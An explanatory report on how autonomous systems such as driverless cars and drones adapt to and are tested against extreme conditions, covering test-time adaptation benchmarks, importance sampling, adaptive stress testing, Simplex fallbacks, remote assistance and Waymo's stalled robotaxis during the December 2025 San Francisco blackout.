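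Scoring a lost batch as zero is harsh for video, because consecutive frames are often nearly identical and a car could reuse its last answer. It is fairer when something new appears in the missing frames, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

Stopping adaptation partway can also sharply reduce accuracy. With a one-second budget, most of the gradient-based methods had to stop after about 20 of the 781 batches or fewer. Five of the six then fell to 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because they relied on running averages of μ and σ that had not yet settled. The sixth, SHOT-IM, had kept the averages from training and stayed at 32%.

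### Small batches, mixed conditions and new objects

These tests used batches of 64 images from a single kind of corruption, in random order. One camera recording 30 frames a second needs 2.1 seconds to fill such a batch, and a car travelling at 40 mph covers 38 metres in that time. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of a shop where about 53 cameras share a model and together can fill a batch every 40 milliseconds.

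Smaller batches would be ready sooner, but they give unreliable averages. Niu and colleagues measured how Tent changed ResNet-50's 18% accuracy in less convenient conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy with Tent |
|---|---|
| One image at a time | 0.1% |
| All 15 corruptions mixed together | 2.3% |
| Images arriving one class at a time | 2.1% |

When a batch mixes dark and foggy images, normalisation uses a single mean, μ, that suits neither. When every image in a batch shows a bus, normalisation can remove the features that distinguish a bus from other objects. A similar problem could arise in a traffic jam, where a car would collect many similar images in a row.

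Networks that normalise each image separately avoid part of this problem. Tent raised the average accuracy of one such network, a vision transformer, from 30% to 48% when processing one image at a time, but lowered its accuracy on images corrupted by frost from 26.5% to 16.9%. SAR raised the average to 56% and did better than the unadapted network on every type of corruption. For mixed conditions, *MoETTA* (2025) reports higher accuracy than seven earlier methods in all six of its test settings.

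ImageNet-C also contains no new types of object. If a flood carries a shed into the road and the network has no class for sheds, every class it can choose is wrong, and lowering entropy raises its confidence in one of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) mentions a few methods that raise entropy instead, including AUTO, which updates the model on unknown samples. A system must recognise that an object is unknown before it can treat it differently, and confidence-based detectors often miss unknown objects.

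### Artificial corruption and real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how models that label every pixel of a street scene performed on artificially corrupted images and on ACDC, a collection of driving images taken in real fog, snow, rain and darkness. The correlation between the models' average scores on the two was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night.

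Artificial snow is therefore useful for choosing between models, while artificial fog is much less so. None of the models adapted during use, so these correlations don't show whether gains from adaptation carry over to real weather.

Average gains on corruption benchmarks also depend heavily on the noise corruptions. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark with small images and ten classes. Tent improved accuracy by 28 percentage points on noise but only 5 on weather, partly because weather had reduced the original model's accuracy less. Each method reduced accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly mild ones such as light fog, where the original model was already right at least 90% of the time. This is a reason to adapt only after detecting a serious change.

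### Tests on driving data

Real weather has produced modest gains. Song, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *CD-Buffer*, trained an object detector on clear daytime street scenes and tested it on the ACDC images. Their method suppresses the features that have changed most and adds small trainable layers to compensate. A lighter version does this in only one part of the network. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and reward a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms:

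| Version | Fog | Snow | Rain | Night | Frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16.5 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 73 |
| CD-Buffer | 24.5 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 8.9 | 16 |
| Lighter version | 24.2 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 36 |

The detector scored only 24.8 on clear-weather images. Adaptation brought it almost back to that score in fog and recovered about a fifth of the loss at night. The comparison is rough because the clear images came from a different dataset. On the workstation graphics card that Song and colleagues used, only the lighter version can keep up with a camera recording 30 frames a second. Both versions adapted to batches of 16 images, which one such camera takes about half a second to collect.

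Unlike an image classifier, a driving system can get feedback by comparing where it expected the car to be with where the car went. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses this comparison alongside entropy to adapt models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. After each update, the method checks whether the new parameters would have predicted the car's latest position better than the old ones. If not, it restores the old ones.

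On data-centre graphics processors, the update takes an average of 20 milliseconds per frame, ranging from 8 to 47 depending on the model. It changes about one parameter in 10,000. Severe artificial noise caused extra collisions in six models' planned paths, and the update removed an average of 30% of them. For UniAD, one of the six, the collision rate was 0.29% with clean images, 0.95% with noise, and 0.72% with noise and adaptation. When Fang and colleagues left out the check on each update, UniAD's rate was 0.96%, slightly worse than with no adaptation.

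They also report that the method recovered an average of 36% of the accuracy that the six models had lost in their planned paths. The average falls to 25% when one model is excluded. Noise had increased that model's error by only 2 centimetres, and adaptation removed 95% of that increase.

As with the drones, recovery was slower than the updates. In one scene with altered brightness, the planned path was still improving between the 10th and 15th frames. If these were the dataset's standard frames, which are half a second apart, the improvement took about seven seconds. In a separate test that allowed only one update before planning, adaptation recovered 9% of the drop in a combined score for safety, comfort and progress.

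Most of these results come from recorded drives, in which the model's plan doesn't affect the car. Fang and colleagues also describe a simulated drive in which UniAD, given corrupted images, hit a vehicle that cut in front of it. With adaptation, it completed the route without a collision. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) used a real vehicle, with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare and wet roads. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the model before those drives, so it did not have to adapt on the road.

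## Can testing find dangerous conditions before they occur?

Testing can reveal many dangerous conditions before they occur, which gives engineers weeks or months to respond, while a deployed system may have seconds. The best methods find failures in thousands of times fewer runs than it would take to wait for them to happen by chance. Researchers can also generate storms, heatwaves and street scenes that nobody has recorded. But these tests depend on a simulator and on somebody's choice of what to vary, so a system can pass them all and still fail in an event they left out.

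### Waiting for failures

The simplest test is to run a system and count its failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. After 1,000 such trials, the bound is 0.3%, so the system could still plausibly fail once in every 333 trials.

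Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

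Waymo has now reached, or nearly reached, the smaller of these distances. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving in the five areas the data cover.

Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths alone. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car and falling in front of another vehicle. The human death rate includes deaths whoever was at fault, so this death counts as a failure in Kalra and Paddock's sense. A single death raises the distance required from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions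 de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Mileage is even weaker evidence about extreme conditions. Suppose one mile in 100,000 includes a flooded street. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would then include about 2,700 flooded ones. Even if its cars had handled all of them perfectly, their failure rate in floods could still be as high as about one per 900 flooded miles. The record contains almost no driving in snow because, as Waymo notes, the areas it covers don't get appreciable snowfall.

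### Making failures more common

Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but a plain simulation still has to wait for failures. If *n* runs estimate a failure probability *p*, the standard error as a fraction of *p* is:

√[(1 − *p*)/(*n* × *p*)]

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with an error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years.

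Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Let *P*(*x*) be the real probability of a scenario *x*, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The estimate is:

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

*I*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. If the test makes a scenario 1,000 times more common than it really is, each failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure.

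Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only when somebody steps into the road and the camera misses them. Each event has a one-in-1,000 chance per run, and the two are independent, so the car crashes about once in a million runs. A tester raises both chances to one in two. The car now crashes in about a quarter of the runs, so the tester counts each crash as 0.000001/0.25, or 0.000004, of a crash. If 80 of 300 runs end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 80 × 0.000004/300, or 1.07 in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, which would take about 100 million runs to match at the original chances.

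Importance sampling can also underestimate the crash rate, yet appear precise, if the tester overlooks a way the system can fail. Suppose low sun can blind the same car and cause a crash, again once in a million runs, and the tester hasn't made low sun more common. The true crash rate is now two in a million. But 300 runs have only a 0.03% chance of including a low-sun crash, so the tester would almost certainly get an estimate near one in a million, still with an apparent error of about 10%.

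### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that the tester doesn't already know about. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set up a contest between the system and a search agent that controls the disturbances around it, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. The agent learns by reinforcement learning from these rewards:

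- a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if it ends without one, which grows with the distance by which the system escaped
- at each earlier step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance that the agent chose

The penalty shows which harmless runs came closest to failure, so the agent can learn before it has caused one. The logarithms steer it towards failures that might really happen. Suppose a drone crashes after three gusts in a row that each have a one-in-ten chance, and also after two sensor errors that each have a one-in-1,000 chance. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the gusts and −13.8 for the sensor errors, so the gusts, which are 1,000 times more likely, earn a higher reward. Without the logarithms, the agent could settle for far-fetched failures. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, causing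 a collision that no driving system could avoid.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They had only the finished program and could not see its internal state, so the agent chose the starting numbers, or seeds, of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the team could replay any near-collision exactly.

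A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. This is useful after a software update, when engineers want to know whether a fix has introduced a new fault.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to cars and found that a neural network agent discovered more probable failures than the earlier tree search, with less computation. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method still tended to produce unavoidable crashes and to rediscover the same few types of failure. Adding knowledge of driving to the search produced a larger and more varied set of failures.

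For extremes, the main weakness is how the method calculates likelihood. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent given the simulator's current state. Suppose a severe gust has a one-in-100 chance at each step. Ten in a row then have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the agent would almost never choose them. In a real storm, one severe gust makes the next much more likely. If that chance is 90%, ten in a row have a probability of about one in 260. A simulator that doesn't represent the storm would therefore steer the agent away from the conditions a tester most needs to see.

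### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to test driverless cars. It is the best-known combination of learned search and importance sampling. The surrounding vehicles mostly behave normally, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network has learned.

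Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on problems like this because nearly all driving is uneventful and contains almost no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

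For the main tests, the training penalised crashes with large importance weights, meaning crashes that the test produced too rarely compared with real traffic. This pushes the network to produce them more often, which reduces the problem in the low-sun example.

On a simulated two-lane road, the car crashed in 0.000016% of 400-metre drives in normal traffic and 0.32% in the trained traffic, so each crash in the trained traffic counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash on average. To reach the same precision, the researchers needed 190 million drives in normal traffic but 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Those drives would include about 30 crashes in normal traffic and about 290 in the trained traffic. The test in trained traffic requires more crashes because some crashes count more than others, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate the estimate.

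The method was similarly efficient at a simulated German roundabout and worked for a second driving model without retraining. Feng and colleagues then had a real car respond to virtual traffic on two test tracks, so it could "crash" without damage.

Later papers have extended this idea. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same kind of learning to generate test environments that adapt to the vehicle. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) focuses on training instead of testing, and aims to make a driving policy robust to rare situations. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) addresses the shortage of informative moments with a "risk field", which gives the learner continuous feedback about danger instead of feedback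 only after a crash.

These tests are much better at measuring rare crashes in familiar traffic than at finding unfamiliar conditions. Feng and colleagues took the real probabilities, *P*(*x*), from recordings of ordinary driving. If nobody in the recordings drove the wrong way through floodwater, *P*(*x*) for that scenario is zero, so any crash it causes has zero weight.

### Creating extremes nobody has recorded

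Testing a system against an unprecedented event requires creating an example of one. One option is extreme-event-aware (η-) learning, the method of Chang and Sapsis described earlier. It makes a single measure of the severity of a model's outputs, such as the heaviest rainfall anywhere on a map, follow a specified distribution.

The model generates whole rainfall maps, which an engineer could use to test a drainage system or a flood warning. Even a guessed distribution of the maximum rainfall can be useful here, because a test case has to be plausible but doesn't need an accurate probability. However, matching that distribution doesn't ensure that the generated storms have realistic shapes, because a cloudburst over one suburb and a storm across a whole region can have the same maximum.

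Hakim and Agrawal began with a real storm instead. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and hit Canada. They looked for a small change to the atmosphere that would have sent it west into the United States, as Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. Their weather model, NeuralGCM, combines physical equations with a neural network, and a computer can calculate how each part of the starting conditions affects the forecast. The search repeats this cycle 1,000 times:

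1. Run the model for two days from the current version of the starting conditions.
2. Measure how far the result is from an intense storm at Sandy's landfall point.
3. Adjust the starting conditions slightly to reduce that gap, with penalties for large changes and for unrealistic jumps in the first hour.

Without changes, the model took Fiona towards Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa, but the changes turned the storm west and deepened it to 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes of similar size, and none produced a storm anything like it. The search can therefore find a disaster that a much larger number of ordinary simulations might miss.

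The model's grid is far too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Its unaltered forecast had Fiona at 985–990 hPa for most of the period, while the real storm was at 930–935 hPa. On a finer grid, the altered starting conditions produced a weaker storm, at 929 hPa, though it was still stronger than Sandy. The new storm's strength also depends on how heavily the user chooses to penalize large changes to the starting conditions. A penalty five times as large gives about 940 hPa, and no penalty gives 896 hPa.

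The method also does not estimate how likely the storm is. The storm drew on a mass of cold air about as cold as any that weather balloons had measured over Virginia at that time of year, so the scenario seems to be near the edge of what is possible. That makes it useful for an emergency exercise but much less useful for setting insurance prices.

A third option is to run so many forecasts that some turn out extreme. Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, used an AI weather model to make 7,424 forecasts, each 15 days long, from each day of that summer. Together, the forecasts contain about 28,000 years of simulated weather. An outcome with a one-in-1,000 chance has a 5% chance of appearing in a standard ensemble of 50 forecasts, but it would appear about seven times in 7,424.

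The real temperature was outside the range of all 50 forecasts in the physics-based ensemble for 5.8% of the summer's heat extremes, compared with 0.6% for the large AI ensemble. Any ensemble covers more outcomes as it grows, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the AI ensemble's hottest forecasts are realistic. However, Risser and colleagues report that the two ensembles had comparable forecast skill.

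They also compared the large ensemble with extreme value theory. Across 30% of the world's land, the ensemble produced heat beyond the range the theory gave when applied to small physics-based ensembles. If the AI model is right, a company that relied on the theory alone would have planned for heatwaves that were too mild in those places. One reason for caution is that the model receives no direct information about the land surface, including soil dryness, which can make a heatwave hotter. All the forecasts also start from the real weather of 2023, so they show how much worse that summer could have been, not what a different summer might bring.

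### Generated driving scenes

Self-driving car companies now generate rare scenes too. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system that produces artificial camera images and matching data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Its examples include a tornado, a street on fire, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can request a scene in words, change the weather in a recorded drive, or test what would have happened if the car had behaved differently.

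The system builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive worlds and was trained on a huge collection of videos. Waymo argues that this training gives the system information about situations that the company's own cars have never recorded. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company uses the generated worlds to train its driving technology on unusual scenarios.

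Waymo's announcement, published in February 2026, gives no figure for how much this training improves its driving. The company's flood incident two months later shows that being able to generate a flood is not the same as being able to drive safely near one. It doesn't show that the generated floods were useless, since Waymo may not have trained that version of its software on them, and still water in a cul-de-sac is unlike a flooded 40 mph road.

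Measured gains from simulated training are easier to find for drones than for driving. RAPTOR trained only on simulated drones and then flew ten real ones. Its designers could use well-understood equations to simulate different weights and motor strengths. No equally simple equations describe how a flooded street looks or how a car behaves in it, so the drone results may not carry over to generated driving scenes.

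Better use of ordinary data may also reduce the need for artificial extremes. In *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events*, Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2026) ran several slightly different copies of a simulation that was inaccurate but needed little computing power. Where the copies diverged quickly, small disturbances were growing, which often happens before an extreme. They gave this information to a neural network as an extra input. On some measures of how often a simulated flow reached extreme values, the network did better than one of the same type trained without that input on 20 times as much data from simulations that needed more computing power. The test used idealised flows, so the gain in real weather could be smaller.

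### Events that nobody has imagined

Matthiesen and colleagues object that synthetic data can't include an event nobody has thought of. They are right about lists of events, since a tester who writes down storms, earthquakes and cyberattacks will leave something out.

But a tester can also list what the system needs in order to work, and then take those things away. Very different events have the same effects on a driverless car:

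| Assumption | Test | Events that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights work | Switch off every light in a district | Storm, cyberattack, failed substation |
| The car can contact its operator | Cut the mobile network | Earthquake, software fault, overloaded masts |
| The road is where the map shows it | Remove or cover part of the road | Flood, landslide, burst water main |
| Cameras and lidar rarely fail together | Degrade both at once | Heavy rain, smoke, dust |

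Engineers can prepare a car for dark traffic lights without foreseeing the cyberattack that shuts them off. Twenty assumptions give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a simulator can test quickly.

The last row of the table shows a shared failure mode, in which one cause disables parts that are supposed to back each other up. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail in one moment out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million moments. But suppose all the failures happen in heavy rain, which falls 1% of the time, and each sensor then fails independently 10% of the time. Each still fails once in 1,000 moments overall, but both fail together once in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Testing the sensors separately would never reveal this. A test that degrades both at once would show how the system behaves when they fail together, even if the cause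 is something nobody considered.

People can test only the assumptions they have noticed, and a neural network's assumptions aren't written down. The network may depend on some regularity in its training images that its designers have never thought about. Stress testing with a search agent can expose a few of these dependencies, because the agent can find failures without a theory of why they happen. But designers decide what the agent controls. If it can change only the wind and the pedestrians, it will never find failures caused by floodwater.

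Testing can prepare a system for unanticipated events whose effects resemble something in the tests, but nobody can say what share of future events those will be.

### Dependence on the simulator

More runs make an estimate more precise but don't correct errors in the simulator. In the importance sampling example, the tester assumed that the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If it misses one in 100 at dusk, the true crash rate at dusk is ten times the estimate. The calculation would still give a standard error of 10%, because that figure measures only the random variation between runs.

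Search methods make simulator errors a bigger problem, because an agent rewarded for finding failures will exploit a mistake in the simulator as readily as a fault in the system being tested. If simulated tyres lose their grip too easily, the agent may find hundreds of skids that could never happen, but engineers can check and discard these. It is more dangerous if simulated tyres grip too well in the wet, because the agent will find no skids and engineers will have no reason to look for them.

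Testing a real machine can remove some of the simulator's errors. Feng and colleagues' track tests used real steering, brakes and road surfaces, but the traffic was still virtual. Their results therefore depended on how well the recorded driving data represented other drivers, who might behave quite differently in an evacuation.

Testing with generated weather is partly circular. In the experiment with removed storms, an AI weather model that had never seen strong cyclones made the strongest ones too weak. A similar model used to generate unprecedented storms may have the same flaw, and developers would have no observed storm of that strength to compare the results with. They can check whether a second model with different physics produces a similar event from the same starting conditions. Agreement would be reassuring, though both models could share an error.

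### What a passed test doesn't show

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the system tested, under the conditions of the test. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's 271 million miles don't meet that condition exactly, because the company kept changing its software and expanding its service. Waymo relies on a safety case rather than mileage to decide whether a new version is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

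Engineers also lose the bound if they reuse their tests. Suppose a system fails 10 of 1,000 scenarios, and they fix it until it passes all 1,000. The upper bound is no longer 0.3% because they have fitted the system to those scenarios, so they need to test it on 1,000 new ones.

A search that finds no failure provides no such bound, because its runs are not a random sample of real conditions. The agent may have searched in the wrong places or stopped too soon. Lee and colleagues contrast this kind of search with formal verification, which can prove that a mathematical model of a system never breaks a stated rule in any possible run. Formal verification is difficult to apply to large systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model or verify only part of it.

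A system that learns while in use is especially hard to certify through testing, because each update produces a system that nobody has tested. Engineers can instead test how the system adapts. They could introduce a new condition, such as a weak rotor or a jump in electricity demand, at a random moment and measure how long the system takes to restore acceptable performance. If it recovered before a set deadline in all 300 independent trials, engineers could be 95% confident that the chance of a late recovery was below about 1%, for conditions drawn from the same range as those in the trials.

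## What protects people while a deployed system has not yet adapted?

Until a system has adapted, people depend on its fallbacks. A driverless car can brake, pull over or ask a person for help, and its operator can take the whole fleet off the road. These measures mostly work when one car is in trouble. An extreme event can put hundreds of cars in trouble at once and block access to the staff, depots and clear roadsides that the fallbacks rely on.

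Robotaxis provide the best-documented cases, because Waymo has to give regulators dated reports of safety faults. The company has sometimes restricted its cars within a day of an incident, but its repairs have taken weeks or months and haven't always lasted.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller performs better, but nobody can prove that it is safe. Engineers can verify that the simple one will keep the machine safe if it takes over early enough, so a monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and switches controllers in time. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used methods developed for the older 747.

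This suits a neural network that is still adapting, because the monitor only has to calculate whether the simple controller could still save the machine, not whether the network is right.

Suppose a car's simple controller can do nothing except brake. If the car's speed is *v*, the brakes slow it at a rate *a*, and the switch takes a time *t*, it needs:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

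A car travelling at 40 mph on a wet road needs 42 metres to stop if switching from the neural network to the brakes takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes slow the car at 4 metres per second squared. The network can therefore drive until an obstacle is 42 metres ahead, when the system must switch to the brakes.

The proof of safety holds only if those numbers are correct. If water on the road halves the braking, the car needs 82 metres to stop, and the monitor acts 40 metres too late. Engineers could assume the weaker braking all the time, but the car would then brake hard for many things it could have steered around. The monitor also needs to detect the obstacle, and a camera may not show whether water is 5 centimetres deep or 50.

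Simplex reduces the problem of unfamiliar conditions to a few physical quantities, such as grip and visibility, but doesn't remove it. Engineers can at least choose pessimistic values for these quantities.

### Buying time for a slower model

Braking isn't always the best response. A drone that flies into smoke could hover, turn back or land, and the right choice depends on whether the smoke comes from a barbecue or from the building it was about to land on. A large language model may be able to distinguish these cases, but it can take seconds to answer.

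Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, proposed a way to use a slow model safely:

1. A language model converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a fast detector compares that list with others from ordinary operation.
2. If the observation looks too unfamiliar, a generative model starts to reason about what is happening and which fallback plan to use.
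3. Until it answers, the planner follows only paths from which all the fallback plans are still possible.
4. The machine carries out the chosen plan.

The fast detector spotted anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned about the scene in words, even when it used a fairly small language model.

The third step makes the delay tolerable. Suppose the car above detects water 100 metres ahead. It needs 42 metres to stop, so at a steady 40 mph it has 3.2 seconds before it must brake. If it slows to 20 mph straight away, it has nearly 9 seconds, because it covers the remaining distance more slowly and needs only 11 metres to stop. A model that takes five seconds to produce an answer would therefore be fast enough only if the car slows down first. If the water turns out to be a puddle, slowing down will have delayed the passengers by a few seconds.

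Slowing down helps only if the car then stops when it gets no answer or an unclear one. Waymo's car slowed for floodwater in April and then drove into it. The arrangement also works only if the detector flags the anomaly and at least one of the prepared plans is safe.

Some newer driving models reason quickly enough to do it all the time. *Alpamayo-R1* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation of the scene before it plans a path. In road tests it took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 mph moves less than 2 metres. In simulation, it had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that planned paths without reasoning. At that speed, the delay is less of a problem than whether the reasoning is right in a scene unlike anything in training. The simulation result can't settle that, because it is an average over difficult but known cases.

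### When is a stop a safe stop?

SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it can't continue a trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a stop should have to meet some minimum standard to qualify. Under Smith's reading, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help has level 4 automation, which needs no human driver as a backup. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably only level 3.

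A stopped car usually protects its own passengers. Whether it protects anyone else depends on where it stops. One car stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but a dozen can hold up an ambulance, and ambulances are more likely to be out during a disaster.

According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, several of the seven companies surveyed said their cars typically pull over to the side of the road if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. This assumes that the car can find a clear roadside without help. A gridlocked street may have no gap to pull into, and in a flood the water is often deepest at the kerb.

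### Help from people

Remote assistants help when a car's software can't determine what to do. They don't usually steer, though Tesla told a senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes assistants who give information that the driving system can use or reject. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 cars in a fleet of 3,000 that provided over 400,000 rides a week.

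A message takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and a remote assistant in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the assistant is abroad. At 40 mph, a car moves 5 to 9 metres while a question and its answer are in transit, and much further while the assistant looks at the scene and thinks. Other companies told the senator's office that their average one-way delays were between 100 and 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst-case delay was half a second. Remote help is therefore mainly useful to a car that has already slowed down or stopped.

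Assistants also make mistakes. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave it wrong information. All seven companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a car asks for help because it is uncertain, which is also when it is least able to recognise a bad answer. If engineers make it more likely to reject advice, it may reject good advice too and stay stuck.

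### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for an answer.

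In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- **12 noon:** The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable problems for the first few hours.
- **About 3 pm:** Waymo begins to bring some cars back because its own facilities have lost power.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers take longer. Some cars stand still at junctions.
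- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

The service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, told a public hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

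Robotaxis stopped more than 1,500 times during the blackout, but only about half as many cars were involved. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the trouble with dark signals. The total also doesn't show how bad the longest stops were, because a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

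According to SFCTA, at least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks in its early days, out of caution, and they had worked well in smaller outages. At the hearing, its managers said they hadn't ended the service immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back on had been too optimistic.

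It makes sense for a single car to request help before crossing a dark junction, because a wrong decision could cause a crash and waiting for an answer usually takes only a few seconds. The cars had already crossed thousands of similar junctions, but so many had never requested help at the same time.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose staff can clear 30 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after an hour 1,800 requests are waiting. A new request then waits 1,800/30 = 60 minutes.

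The delay starts much sooner than that. A request that arrives 5 minutes into the surge waits 5 minutes, which is long enough to block a junction. The delay also outlasts the surge, because if arrivals fall to 20 a minute after the first hour, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes three hours to clear. Doubling the staff after an hour, with 60 requests still arriving each minute, would keep the backlog at 1,800 and cut the wait only to 30 minutes.

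The example assumes an endless supply of cars. In a real fleet, a car waiting for an answer can't reach another junction and send another request. Suppose there are 600 cars and each sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. At first they send the same 60 requests a minute. As more cars get stuck, fewer requests come in, until the fleet settles at 300 cars driving and 300 waiting. The moving cars then send 30 requests a minute, which is the most the staff can handle, and each car waits 10 minutes for an answer.

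The backlog stops growing only because half the fleet is standing still in the road. An operator that tracked only how many requests its staff cleared would see a steady 30 a minute and might conclude that the system was keeping up.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may answer a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is waiting. Starting with the cars that block the most traffic would work better, but this requires a system that treats the fleet as a whole.

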